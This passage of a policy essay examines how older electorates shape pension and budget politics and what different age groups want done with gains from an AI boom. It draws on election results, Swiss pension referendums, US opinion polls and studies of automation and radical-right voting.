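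Small inheritances can still matter a great deal to the people who receive them. An heir with $50,000 who inherits another $50,000 doubles their wealth, while an heir with $2 million who inherits $1 million increases theirs by half. Inheritance can therefore reduce relative inequality while widening the gap in dollars, at least until the poorer heir spends the money.

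## Elections and budgets: what older electorates have obtained

Young people need not wait decades to inherit the gains from an AI boom if governments tax those gains and spend the money on schools, housing or cash payments. To do that, governments have to win elections, and older people cast a growing share of the votes.

### The voting weight of older people

Nearly 22 percent of people in the European Union are 65 or older, as the Oxford political economist Tim Vlandas notes in *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe*. Their share of the electorate is higher because children cannot vote, and their share of votes cast is higher still because older people turn out at higher rates.

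In the 2024 US presidential election, about 75 percent of citizens over 65 voted, compared with about 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. In Japan's 2024 lower-house election, turnout was about 68 percent among people in their sixties and 35 percent among people in their twenties. Germany has less room for such a gap, because 82.5 percent of all eligible voters took part in its 2025 election. Britain has no official count of turnout by age, so researchers rely on surveys.

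The table converts the OECD's old-age ratios into shares of the population aged 20 and over. It then shows what the over-65s' share of the vote would be if 80 percent of them and 60 percent of younger adults voted, the same gap as in the earlier voting example.

| Country | Over-65s, % of adults, 2024 | % of voters, 2024 | % of adults, 2054 | % of voters, 2054 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 29 | 30 | 36 |
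| United Kingdom | 25 | 31 | 32 | 38 |
| Italy | 30 | 36 | 43 | 51 |
| Japan | 35 | 42 | 44 | 52 |
| South Korea | 23 | 28 | 46 | 53 |

On these assumptions, over-65s are a minority of voters in all five countries today and become a slim majority in three of them by 2054. In Britain and the United States, they still need younger voters' support to form a majority at mid-century.

Switzerland's electorate is older still. *Contraddizioni di una democrazia che invecchia* (Antonioli Mantegazzini, Bordignon and Gatti, 2026) reports a median age above 53 for eligible voters and 60 for those who actually vote. Older Swiss people vote twice as often as young ones, according to an analysis by the think tank Avenir Suisse cited in *Die Hälfte der Schweizer Abstimmenden ist über 60* (Julier, 2026). Roughly a quarter of Swiss residents are foreign citizens, many of whom pay pension contributions but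 cannot vote on pensions.

### From older voters to slower growth

In *Aging advanced capitalist democracies* (2026), Vlandas argues that older voters' influence slows the economy, and tests a chain of four steps with data from 21 rich democracies since the 1960s. Older voters care more than other people about pensions and less about childcare, family policy and education. They are less likely to punish a government for low growth or unemployment. Governments therefore protect pensions at the expense of public investment, and respond less to recessions. Lower investment then reduces growth.

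Vlandas had set out much of the evidence three years earlier in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia* (2023). That evidence is strongest on what older people want. Across 12 OECD countries, older people were generally less supportive of education spending than younger people, and in most of those countries the gap between age groups was larger than the gap between income groups. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, older people were more likely to oppose moving money from pensions to unemployment insurance and help for young jobseekers. Another study of 22 countries found lower support for education among older people even after adjusting for cohort effects, so the difference is not only due to when they were born.

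For the second step, Vlandas and Abel Bojar studied voting in 65 elections in more than 25 countries since 2000. Pensioners were less likely to vote for the governing parties when inflation was high, but not when unemployment was high. Stock market performance had no statistically significant effect on pensioners' votes, even though many own shares or have private pensions.

None of those elections took place during an AI boom, but the results suggest how pensioners might react to one. A government that let AI shut young people out of office jobs would lose few pensioners' votes over it, and would gain few from rising share prices. Cheaper goods would probably help it more. The evidence is limited because everyone voting in the same election faces the same national inflation and unemployment rates. Although the surveys include many voters, the comparison rests on 65 sets of economic conditions,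 most from a period of low inflation.

Vlandas shows that spending on old age has risen with the share of older people in more than 30 countries since 1980. Part of this rise is automatic, because a country with more pensioners pays more pensions even if its laws do not change. Evidence that this spending comes at the expense of the young is more telling. American states and school districts with more older residents spend less on education, and OECD countries that spend more on the old have less capacity to spend on childcare and schools. But a district with many retirees may have fewer pupils, so spending per child is a better test than total spending.

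The last step is the hardest to establish. Countries with older populations have grown more slowly, and growth has fallen as countries have aged. But a shrinking workforce slows GDP growth whatever voters want. Rich countries also tend to be older, and they had less room than poorer ones to grow by copying technology from abroad.

Vlandas's 2026 article uses several methods to deal with such problems. Fixed-effects regressions compare each country with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between countries. An instrumental variable isolates the part of ageing that has an outside cause, so that slow growth cannot explain it. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of ageing's effect on growth occurs through government policy.

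A good instrument can show that ageing slows growth, but not that older voters are responsible. Separating their influence from that of a smaller workforce depends on the mediation analysis, which assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the budget and growth. A debt crisis breaks this assumption because it reduces growth and also leads ministers to cancel roads and research projects, while pensions continue because the law requires them. In the data, this would look much like the influence of older voters.

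The effect on growth could also be real but small. If the political weight of older voters cut public investment by 0.5 percent of GDP every year, and that investment would have earned a 10 percent return, annual growth would be about 0.05 percentage points lower. In Dynan and colleagues' first three AI scenarios, productivity growth rises by ten times as much, or 0.5 percentage points.

### Pensioners' opinions and spending per pensioner

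In *Interrogating the Political Economy of Age*, a reply to Vlandas's 2023 essay, the political economist Kate Alexander-Shaw doubts that retired people share a fixed set of economic interests or vote consistently enough to secure them. In Britain, 60 percent of over-65s named the economy as an important problem. Four in ten pensioners wanted higher spending on education, while only three in ten wanted it on pensions. Alexander-Shaw attributes this partly to family ties and a sense of fairness.

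The poll is evidence against the idea that pensioners are purely selfish, but it does not show how they would vote when money is short. People can want more spent on schools without being willing to give up anything for it. British pensioners also had the triple lock when they answered, so some may have thought pension spending was already rising fast enough. People in the four-country survey, by contrast, had to choose between pensions and help for the unemployed, and older people were more likely to defend pensions.

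Alexander-Shaw accepts a weaker version of the argument, that older people are more tolerant of a poor economy. Government approval had begun to recover among Britons over 65 but not among younger people. She suggests that the right-leaning press, as well as pensioners' secure incomes, may have contributed to this difference. She also questions the link Vlandas draws between ageing and independent central banks that keep inflation low, since low inflation also suited many businesses and investors.

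A different objection comes from budget data, where pension spending can rise as a share of GDP even as the average pension falls relative to GDP per person. Spending as a share of GDP equals the share of pensioners in the population multiplied by the average pension relative to GDP per person. If pensioners go from 20 to 25 percent of the population while the average pension falls from 45 to 40 percent of GDP per person, spending rises from 9 to 10 percent of GDP.

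Markus Tepe and Pieter Vanhuysse examined pension spending in OECD democracies between 1980 and 2002. Vlandas reports that they found countries with more older people spend more on pensions, but don't necessarily provide more generous ones, because budgets are tighter. Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt's voting model predicts the same combination. This seriously weakens the claim that a rising pension bill proves older voters are winning.

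It does not show that older voters have no influence, however, because spending data do not record what governments would have done with a younger electorate. In the example, holding the average pension at 40 percent of GDP per person may have taken a political fight if the finance ministry wanted 35 percent. The Atlantic Council article cites research that found a bias towards older people in the policies of 29 democracies. That bias could have existed long before the electorate aged, so it does not contradict Tepe and Vanhuysse.

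### The Swiss votes on a 13th pension payment

Parties offer voters a whole programme, so it is hard to tell from a general election what voters want on pensions. Swiss voters decide many questions one at a time. In March 2024, 58.2 percent of them approved a 13th monthly public pension payment each year, which raises annual pensions by a twelfth for rich and poor pensioners alike. Turnout was almost 60 percent, compared with an average of 46.7 percent in the previous five years, according to Antonioli Mantegazzini and colleagues. Surveys after the vote found much stronger support among pensioners than among the youngest voters.

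Older people could not have won the vote alone, because about half of those who voted were under 60. Even if three-quarters of voters aged 60 and over said yes, about four in ten younger voters must have done so too.

On the same day, about 74 percent of voters rejected a proposal from the youth wing of the centre-right FDP to raise the retirement age to 66 (Bach 2026, *Des résultats en demi-teinte*). People already retired had nothing to lose from it. Even if every voter over 60 opposed the proposal, nearly half of those under 60 must have done so too. The people who would have had to work longer were therefore a large part of the opposition.

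The 2024 vote left open who would pay for the extra pension. After long negotiations, parliament chose a permanent rise in value added tax (VAT), as Fehlmann explains in *Höhere Mehrwertsteuer zur Finanzierung der 13. AHV-Rente*. The standard rate would have risen from 8.1 to 8.5 percent in 2028, bringing in about 1.4 billion francs a year. Together with the federal government's normal contribution, this revenue would have covered only about half the cost.

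Voters rejected even this additional financing for the Swiss state pension (AHV) on 29 November 2026, with 55.2 percent of voters and 24 of the 26 cantons against, according to Moneycab's *AHV-Zusatzfinanzierung wird von Volk und Ständen verworfen* (2026). The extra pension still goes ahead, and about 2.7 million pensioners receive it for the first time in December, at a cost of almost 4.3 billion francs, or roughly 1,600 francs each.

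This time older voters lost. *Die Resultate vom Sonntag live* (Schutter, Helfenberger and Natter, 2026) reports that in a poll before the vote, 55 percent of over-65s supported the tax and 55 percent of people aged 18 to 39 opposed it. The vote itself split in the same direction, according to *Über 65-Jährige stimmten für Mehrwertsteuererhöhung* (Manser, 2026). If over-65s cast 40 percent of the votes and split as they had in the poll, only about 38 percent of all younger voters supported the tax.

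Self-interest can explain how older people voted, even though pensioners pay VAT too. A pensioner who spends 30,000 francs a year on goods taxed at the standard rate would have paid about 110 francs more, far less than the 1,600 francs the tax would have helped secure. In Browning's model, a worker accepts higher contributions in return for a larger pension later. Younger voters faced a different choice because the pension was already law, so a 50-year-old could vote against the tax and hope to get the pension anyway. Lukas Golder, a political scientist at the polling institute gfs.bern, said that young people do not know whether they will ever benefit from the public pension.

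Party mattered as well as age. Manser reports that support for the tax came mainly from people with green or left-wing views. The right-wing SVP wanted to fund the pension by cutting other government spending. The FDP argued that the tax would hurt household budgets and small firms, and called for structural pension reform, including discussion of a higher retirement age. Some on the left also disliked the tax. Bach, writing in the left-leaning newspaper Le Courrier, welcomed its defeat because the tax would have spared people on high incomes and made pensioners help pay for their own increase.

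The result leaves the pension fund short of about 4 billion francs a year, according to Blick's *Baume-Schneider s'exprime sur le financement de l'AVS* (2026). Social affairs minister Elisabeth Baume-Schneider warned before the vote that a rejection would mean considering benefit cuts and a higher retirement age. Blunschi (2026), in *So verfahren ist die Lage nach dem AHV-Steuerdebakel*, sees hardly any proposal that could win a majority. For now the fund is covering the shortfall from its reserves, which today's workers will probably have to refill, a transfer to the old that no vote approved as a package.

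### Pension disputes in Britain, France and Germany

In July 2024, Britain's new Labour government limited the winter fuel payment, worth £200 or £300 a year, to pensioners on certain means-tested benefits. The number of recipients fell from about 11 million to 1.5 million. After heavy criticism and poor local election results, ministers restored it in June 2025 for pensioners with incomes of up to £35,000, about three-quarters of the total. The government kept roughly a quarter of the original saving by excluding better-off pensioners.

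The reversal cost about £1.25 billion a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimated in 2025 that by 2030 the triple lock would cost about £15.5 billion a year more than linking pensions to earnings alone, about three times the original estimate. Yet, as Vlandas notes, neither Labour nor the Conservatives have risked scrapping it.

The Conservatives have an obvious electoral reason to keep the pension guarantee. In 2019, nearly 70 percent of people over 70 voted for them, while 56 percent of those aged 18 to 24 chose Labour. They had also learned the risk of threatening older people's property in 2017, when, Alexander-Shaw writes, their plan to use housing wealth to pay for social care contributed to the loss of their majority. Labour's position is harder to explain by its voters' ages, because it won in 2024 with a comparatively young coalition. It may want to win over older people,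 or fear that younger ones would also resent losing a guarantee they hope to use.

In 2023 the French government raised the minimum retirement age from 62 to 64, despite strikes and large demonstrations. At the end of 2025, parliament suspended the increase until after the 2027 presidential election. The increase affected people still in work and took nothing from those already drawing a pension. Its suspension is therefore better evidence of the influence of workers than of pensioners.

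A smaller dispute in 2024 did concern current pensioners. Michel Barnier's government planned to delay the annual pension increase from January to July 2025. Marine Le Pen's party cited the delay as one of its reasons for helping to bring down the government. After the government fell, the existing rule applied automatically, and pensions rose by 2.2 percent in January without a new law.

In Germany, resistance came from young politicians. The coalition government wanted a law that would keep pensions at 48 percent of average pay until 2031 and use that higher level as the starting point for later pensions. Eighteen young Christian Democrat members of parliament, enough to deny the coalition its majority, objected to the cost after 2031. Parliament nevertheless passed the law in December 2025, and the rebels gained plans for a commission on further reform.

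### Where governments have cut pensions

Older electorates have not blocked every cut. Britain began raising its state pension age from 66 to 67 in 2026, Germany's is rising to 67 by 2031, and Denmark and Italy have linked theirs to life expectancy. These changes can save large sums. A two-year delay removes a tenth of the lifetime pension of someone who would have drawn it for 20 years.

But almost all of that loss falls on people who have not yet retired. Governments typically announce a higher pension age many years ahead, exempt everyone already drawing a pension, and phase it in for the rest. Younger workers pay lower contributions than they otherwise would, but they also lose part of their own pension. A higher retirement age is therefore good evidence that governments can limit pension costs, but not that they can take money from current pensioners. Greece did cut pensions already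 in payment during its debt crisis, under pressure from its foreign creditors.

The Economist argued more broadly in November 2026 that baby boomers' political power has passed its peak. According to the article, which appeared in German as NewsFlix's *Warum immer mehr Regierungen ihre Babyboomer vor den Bus werfen* (2026), older people's incomes are falling relative to those of working-age people, younger people are building up more wealth, and governments are increasingly adopting policies that help the young.

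Much of the article's case depends on how poor older people used to be. In the mid-1960s, almost 30 percent of Americans over 65 were below the poverty line, compared with 10 percent of those of working age. These figures match the Census Bureau's official series, which puts poverty among over-65s at 28.5 percent in 1966. In Canada, 47 percent of older households were poor in 1976 under a broader definition of poverty, compared with 15 percent of people aged 18 to 64. In 1961, the median British pensioner household had 30 percent less to live on after taxes, benefits and housing costs than the median working-age household.

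Governments then raised pensions, linked them to wages or prices, and added help with housing, heating and transport. The Economist says they did so because politicians could no longer ignore older people once their numbers grew, and because strong economic growth gave governments money to win them over. An AI boom could give governments similar money to spend, and older voters are now far more numerous, but their need is smaller. In Britain the 1980s expansion followed newspaper reports of pensioners freezing to death, and wealthier pensioners would find it harder to arouse the same sympathy.

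Other data only partly support the claim of a recent reversal. American households under 40 have gained wealth quickly since 2019, but the Federal Reserve's latest survey shows the youngest families losing ground to the oldest since 2022. American policy does not fully fit the claim either, since the 2025 tax law favoured people over 65.

Pensioners' relative incomes can also fall without governments having turned against them, because pensions indexed to prices lag behind wages whenever real wages grow. To show a change in political power, The Economist would have to point to new government decisions.

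### How much age explains

Income does not explain the differences between age groups. Older Britons are more likely than younger ones to support pension increases even when wages and prices are flat. This holds for both renters and homeowners, although the gap is larger among owners. The divide between older Conservative voters and younger Labour voters appears among both graduates and people with no qualifications, and it has been growing.

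Age is a weaker explanation of who wins. In the Swiss poll, 45 percent of over-65s did not support a tax meant to protect their own pension, so they were far from united. Most British pensioners recovered a small benefit, but the better-off still lost it. In France, parliament suspended a rise in the retirement age that would not have affected anyone already retired.

Losing a benefit may also provoke resistance at any age. In July 2025, a month after restoring winter fuel payments, the British government dropped most of its planned cuts to disability benefits after its own members of parliament rebelled. Many of those affected were of working age. If governments find it hard to take money from disabled adults as well as pensioners, they protect pensions partly because they are reluctant in general to make identifiable people poorer.

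Existing law probably explains most of the rise in total pension spending. In the US projections, the growing number of beneficiaries per worker raises pension costs relative to payroll by more than 40 percent by 2085 if the average benefit keeps pace with wages, whether or not older Americans vote. Their votes matter more when the law forces a decision, as it will in 2032 when Social Security's retirement reserves run out.

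Older voters have often kept the benefits they already had, with help from workers who expect to claim them later. Switzerland's 13th monthly pension payment is the clearest recent case of a new benefit, and voters approved it without having to choose a tax to fund it. AI revenue could make such votes more common, because a government with a surplus can offer pensioners more without saying who will pay. Younger people would lose the schools, housing or tax cuts that the same money could have funded.

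Vlandas considers several ways to change these incentives. Lowering the voting age to 16 would have little effect because it would add few people, many of whom would not vote. Compulsory voting would do more. In the earlier table, equal turnout lowers the over-65s' share of Japanese voters in 2054 from 52 to 44 percent. Later retirement would keep more older people in work, where they face the same risks as younger colleagues, but only if employers are willing to keep them.

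He puts most weight on linking pensions to economic growth, which would give pensioners a reason to reward governments that achieve it. The link would also give them a direct share of AI gains, even if those gains came as profits instead of wages. But the government would lose the saving that price indexation brings during a boom. Pensioners would also have to accept smaller pensions in a recession, and a government that tried to cut them would face the same voters who got the winter fuel payment restored.

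## Surveys and experiments: what each age group wants done with AI gains

Voters have not yet had to decide who should receive AI revenue, so the most direct evidence of what each age group wants comes from opinion polls. In US polls, sharing AI gains has wide support at every age as long as companies appear to pay, but opinion splits sharply by age when younger workers have to pay for older people's benefits.

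### Expectations and job worries

Young adults are the most pessimistic about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) reports a February survey about the next 20 years. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked roughly 1,300 adults about the next ten years, in February and March and again in June and July. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covers 1,690 adults surveyed on 18 and 19 June.

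| Percent of each age group | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be bad for society (Pew Research Center) | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Expect AI to be bad for jobs (Annenberg, summer) | 69 | 57 | 60 | 50 |
| Fear losing their own job or hours to AI (Annenberg, spring) | 29 | 44 | 28 | 8 |
| Are very concerned about AI causing job losses (Verasight) | 44 | 45 | 50 | 47 |
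| Think AI companies have improved their own finances (Verasight) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Think AI companies have worsened their own finances (Verasight) | 30 | 28 | 24 | 20 |

Older Americans are less negative about AI than the young, but not much more hopeful. In the Pew survey, 15 percent of over-65s and 14 percent of under-30s expected AI to be good for society, while 21 percent of over-65s were unsure, compared with 8 percent of under-30s.

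People aged 30 to 49 worry most about their own jobs, although job losses in the payroll data are largest among people in their early twenties. This may be partly because young people who have not been hired have no job to worry about. Few over-65s worry, because 73 percent of them do not work. About 30 percent of those who work are worried, close to the 33 percent of working under-30s and below the 48 percent of workers aged 30 to 49. These groups are small, and the margin of error for the under-30s is about nine points.

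Older people are as likely as the young to be very concerned about job losses from AI, so they seem to care about other people's jobs and could be willing to help displaced workers. But a politician who asks them to share their gains from AI will find that most do not believe they have any. Only one in ten over-65s credited AI companies with improving their finances, even though their age group owns much of the stock market, which AI has lifted. Most older households own few shares, and those that hold index funds may not connect a larger balance with AI.

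### Support for sharing AI wealth

In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, 65 percent of respondents wanted everyone to receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Majorities of Democrats (75 percent), Republicans (62 percent) and independents (57 percent) supported the idea.

Support was strongest among people aged 25 to 44, at 78 to 80 percent. They make up about a third of American adults, so support among everyone else must average about 58 percent. The research group's newsletter gives no sample size, dates or exact wording, so differences of a few points between groups mean little.

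Most groups' first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership, share transfers, retraining and AI safety. One possible reason is that they have longer to collect the returns. Suppose people can choose between $10,000 now and a stake they cannot sell that pays $500 a year for life. A 25-year-old who lives to 85 would receive $30,000 from the stake, while a 75-year-old who lives to the same age would receive $5,000.

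Verasight tested an ownership plan with a randomised experiment. Half of the sample read that a senator had proposed a law to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same proposal with Senator Bernie Sanders named as its sponsor.

| Percent who support the transfer | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
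| Sponsor not named | 81 | 69 | 66 | 62 | 69 |
| Sanders named | 69 | 69 | 61 | 57 | 64 |

Naming Sanders lowered support by five points overall, about the smallest change a sample this size can distinguish from chance. Among Republicans, support fell from 59 to 48 percent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The 12-point drop among under-30s is surprising, but each half of the sample probably contained fewer than 200 of them. Support declined with age in both versions, but a majority of over-65s favoured taking half the stock of AI companies.

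Public ownership gets much less support when the question is worded differently. Opinion Today, a polling newsletter, reports a CNBC poll in which only 19 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own part of American companies, while 49 percent did not and 32 percent were undecided. People may like a fund that belongs to "the American public" and distrust one that belongs to the government, although the two could be the same fund. Verasight also gave people no neutral option, so those without an opinion had to take a side.

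Support also looks weaker when people choose from a list. In early June, 1,000 adults surveyed for Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) could tick any of seven policies. Only 39.9 percent ticked the most popular one, a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans. Free retraining followed with 37.3 percent, and easier access to unemployment benefits with 36.3 percent. Only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing.

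The unemployment option mentioned young workers who cannot find a first job and suggested dropping the usual work-experience requirements. This option best fits the payroll evidence, because people who have never been hired usually cannot claim unemployment insurance.

CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) describes a larger project that tested 79 economic policies and showed people arguments for and against them. This is closer to a real campaign, in which opponents point out the costs. CSAIP, a policy group that wants AI gains to reach all Americans, warns that some policies large enough to match the problem will struggle to win public support.

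### Guaranteed jobs and basic income

A tax on AI companies is more popular when it funds job training or job creation than when it funds a universal basic income (UBI). Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 74 percent of voters supported such a tax to fund job training for displaced workers, and the same share to fund job creation. Support was 70 percent for expanded unemployment insurance and 59 percent for a UBI. Each version taxes AI companies, so the 15-point gap between the job programs and a UBI probably reflects views about who should receive the money and on what terms.

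Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, reports a similar preference in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. Most valued the dignity and purpose of a job, and a government jobs guarantee was more popular than a UBI. Young people were keener than others on the chance to pursue their own interests instead of working, but fewer than 30 percent of any group Ramamurti mentions welcomed it.

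According to Ramamurti, both younger and older Americans leaned towards the jobs guarantee, while the middle-aged were more evenly divided. Ramamurti suggests that this may be because middle-aged people are more likely to be working. They might see a UBI as an addition to their pay, whereas a guaranteed job would offer them little unless they lost their own. Older people may favour the guarantee partly because they will never have to take one of the jobs, and because people who work keep paying pension contributions.

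The scenario makes the answers hard to apply to policy. If machines did almost all paid work, many guaranteed jobs would involve tasks that machines could do more cheaply. People who prefer a job to a cheque may be imagining useful work in care or construction, and could change their minds if the government offered them a different kind of work.

Age made little difference to answers to the more general questions in the same survey. When asked who should own robots and AI systems, respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share. An even larger percentage wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public.

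Yet Blue Rose Research (2026) also concluded that voters want the government to protect people and ensure fairness instead of handing out cheques. This is hard to reconcile with the Just Capital result, where a cash payment came first for most groups. The results may differ because respondents compared cash with different alternatives, and a cheque looks more attractive beside a share in a fund than beside a job.

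Wording can also bias a question in favour of workers. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a choice between federal help for people who lose jobs to AI and incentives for technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Nearly 60 percent chose to help workers. It is more striking that over 40 percent did not, given how unattractive the alternative sounds.

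### Taxing younger workers to protect pensions

In October 2026 the conservative website Townhall published Bolt's *Older Americans Overwhelmingly Favor Higher Taxes on the Young* (2026). The article almost certainly relied on a poll of 2,000 adults that YouGov conducted between 9 and 14 October 2025 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long argued for replacing part of Social Security with private accounts.

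Respondents had to choose between keeping benefits "protected for current retirees, even if that means higher taxes on younger workers" and keeping younger workers "protected from higher taxes, even if that means reducing benefits for current retirees" (Cato Institute, 2026). Overall, 69 percent chose to protect retirees and 31 percent to protect workers. Cato Institute's *New Poll* (2025) gives the results by age, along with those for a flat pension that would pay every retiree about $1,800 a month.

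| Percent of each age group | Under 30 | 30–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect current retirees' benefits | 47 | 57 | 74 | 84 | 89 |
| Support a flat pension | 63 | 57 | 46 | 41 | 34 |

The first row broadly fits Browning's theory that people favour larger pensions more as they near retirement. But a majority of people aged 30 to 44 also sided with retirees, even though workers under 40 lose money from higher contributions in the earlier worked example. Some may want to protect their parents, and others may expect to rely on the same protection later.

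A follow-up question suggests that the second motive matters a great deal. When higher payroll taxes would leave today's workers with less than they had paid in, 61 percent of all respondents opposed them. Only 52 percent of over-65s were in favour, compared with the 89 percent who had chosen to protect benefits. Many older people therefore want their pensions protected but hesitate to give the young a bad deal, so the 89 percent figure alone overstates how ruthless they are.

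Young people's opinions may also be unstable. Half of under-30s thought the system saved or invested their payroll taxes for them, and only 29 percent knew that the money pays for current retirees. The Cato Institute expects that young people would turn against the system if they understood it better. They might instead defend it if they concluded that their own pensions depend on the next generation's willingness to pay.

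Polls that do not force a choice produce very different results:

- **Each option on its own.** In a survey of registered voters, 80 percent opposed higher taxes, 90 percent opposed benefit cuts and 76 percent opposed more borrowing, according to Fox Business' *Americans split on how to save Social Security from insolvency*. Only 22 percent of 18- to 29-year-olds supported benefit cuts.
- **A tax on unnamed people.** AARP's *Survey Finds Wide Support for Raising Taxes to Stabilize Social Security* reports that 85 percent wanted to maintain or increase benefits, even with higher taxes "for some or all Americans".
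- **No stated cost.** AARP, the main American lobby for older people, found in August 2026 that 97 percent of over-65s and 87 percent of people under 50 wanted Congress to make sure that younger generations get the benefits they are earning.

An AARP executive said the last result undermines talk of generational conflict. The result does show that older people wish the young well, but almost anyone can support a benefit when they aren't told who would pay for it. Cato's question has the opposite weakness, because it offers only two options, taxing the young or cutting pensions, when Congress could also tax wealthy retirees or companies, for example.

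Support for a tax increase also depends on whether the question states it as a percentage or in dollars. In Cato's survey, 55 percent supported raising the payroll tax from 12.4 to 16.05 percent, but 77 percent were unwilling to pay an extra $1,300 a year. For someone who earns $60,000, the rate increase would cost about $2,190 a year, including the employer's share.

None of these Social Security questions mentions AI. AI revenue would let politicians avoid choosing between higher taxes on the young and smaller pensions, but pensions would then compete with other uses of the money. In Cato's survey, 64 percent of respondents favoured cutting other government programmes to maintain Social Security.

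In the four-country European survey that Vlandas discusses, older people prioritised protecting pensions over helping the unemployed. That survey did not involve new revenue either, and people may defend an existing pension more strongly than they would claim a share of a windfall.

### Information about automation

People might become more willing to redistribute if AI displaced many more workers, but earlier experiments give little reason to expect that awareness alone would change their minds. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang describes three survey experiments that told American workers about the present and future effects of automation. The information convinced them that machines threaten American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

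In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Aina Gallego and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Spain. They found little evidence, either in an experiment or in a comparison of workers, that people at risk from technology or worried about it were more likely to support compensation. Worried workers instead favoured policies to slow technological change.

These studies predate ChatGPT, and reading about automation affects people much less than losing a job or watching a child fail to find one. AI also threatens a different group of workers. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds that 40 percent of American white-collar workers worry that AI will replace their jobs, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers. White-collar workers vote more and may be better at demanding help, but they may also prefer rules that protect their professions.

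Cato's results suggest that reminding people what others have paid in can matter more. About 61 percent supported reducing high earners' pensions to protect those of low earners. When a similar question mentioned that high earners had paid in more, support was 41 percent. Part of the difference is because the second version let people say they were unsure, and 30 percent did.

### Who pays and who qualifies

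Most polls about AI gains name "AI companies" as the payer, but a company's shareholders, workers or customers ultimately bear the cost. Suppose a $100 billion tax falls entirely on American households that own shares, in proportion to their holdings, and the government divides the money equally among the country's 135 million households. Each household would receive about $740. The next table uses the ownership estimates from the earlier example of a 20 percent rise in share prices.

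| Household | Average tax | Payment | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 70, richest tenth | $9,900 | $740 | −$9,160 |
| Over 70, other nine-tenths | $450 | $740 | +$290 |
| Under 55, other nine-tenths | $90 | $740 | +$650 |

Most older households would gain from a stock transfer, which may help to explain why a majority of over-65s support one. Opposition would come mainly from wealthy owners, many of them old, who are too few to affect a national poll much but can pay for lobbyists and advertising.

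Changing who qualifies would create a different conflict. If the same $100 billion went only to displaced workers, an ordinary household over 70 would lose $450 and receive nothing directly. If it all went to Social Security, it would cover more than 60 percent of the programme's 2025 deficit, but an unemployed 23-year-old would get no immediate help. Someone who supports sharing AI wealth in a poll could have any of these three plans in mind.

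Older people may find a UBI hardest to accept if it replaces part of the public pension. In Cato's survey, 97 percent of over-65s thought that everyone who has paid into Social Security should receive benefits, compared with 71 percent of under-30s. Older people were also much more likely to want pensions to be proportional to past contributions, and a flat UBI would weaken that link.

### Dividing a fixed windfall between age groups

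None of these polls or experiments makes people divide a fixed AI windfall between age groups. A suitable experiment would have each respondent split a fixed sum, such as $100 billion of new tax revenue, between pensions, care for older people, schools, help for young jobseekers, tax cuts for workers, and debt reduction, so that more for one meant less for the others.

Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the money came from a tax on AI profits, and the rest that it came from ordinary economic growth. If only the first group gave more to young jobseekers, people would probably be treating AI money as compensation for the harm AI does. Researchers could also tell some respondents, again chosen at random, how much each age group already receives from the state, or how much its shareholdings have gained in value.

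The experiment would need at least 2,000 respondents, about as many as Cato surveyed. That allows for four age groups and two versions of the question, with about 250 people from each age group answering each version. Groups of that size would give researchers a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share that goes to pensions, if individual answers typically differ from the average by 20 percentage points.

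Asking the same people to choose between two complete plans would also help, because elections rarely let voters set each amount themselves. Someone who wants to give pensions 30 percent of the money might still vote for a plan that gives pensions 70 percent if the other plan gives pensions nothing.

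## Voting studies: whether automation and generational grievance unsettle politics

Four things would suggest that AI or ageing was destabilising a democracy: more votes for parties that reject the established political system, falling trust in democratic institutions, more protest, and governments that fall more often. Each can also be part of normal democratic change. Far-right parties won more than 20 percent of the vote in the 2024 European Parliament election, according to Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (2025), but some of their voters may simply have wanted less immigration. According to the Atlantic Council article, France has had five governments in three years, but each took office under normal constitutional rules.

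### Robots and the radical right in Europe

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, examined 83 parliamentary elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. They had robot counts for each country and industry but not for each region, so they estimated a region's exposure from the industries its people worked in before robots spread.

Suppose a country's carmakers add ten robots per 1,000 workers and its food companies add one. A region with 20 percent of its workers in carmaking and 10 percent in food has a robot exposure of 2.1 (0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 1). A region with 2 percent in carmaking and 28 percent in food has an exposure of 0.48.

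Comparing this exposure directly with votes could mislead, because firms buy more robots in good times, when voters may also be happier with mainstream parties. Anelli and colleagues therefore use an instrumental variable, as Vlandas did for ageing. They predict each region's exposure from robot purchases by the same industries in other countries. If French and Italian carmakers are buying robots too, the reason is probably better robots rather than local conditions in Bavaria.

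With this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure over two years increases the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points. That is substantial for parties that averaged 5.7 percent of the vote, but the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 3.4 points. Without the instrument, the estimate is only 0.8 points.

The instrument fails if robot purchases abroad are linked to a region's votes for some reason other than automation in that region. Chinese competition, for example, may have pushed manufacturers in several countries to automate and eliminated jobs at those firms. Manufacturing regions may have had distinctive politics long before robots arrived. Carmakers also use far more robots than most other firms, so the result could depend heavily on a few car-making regions.

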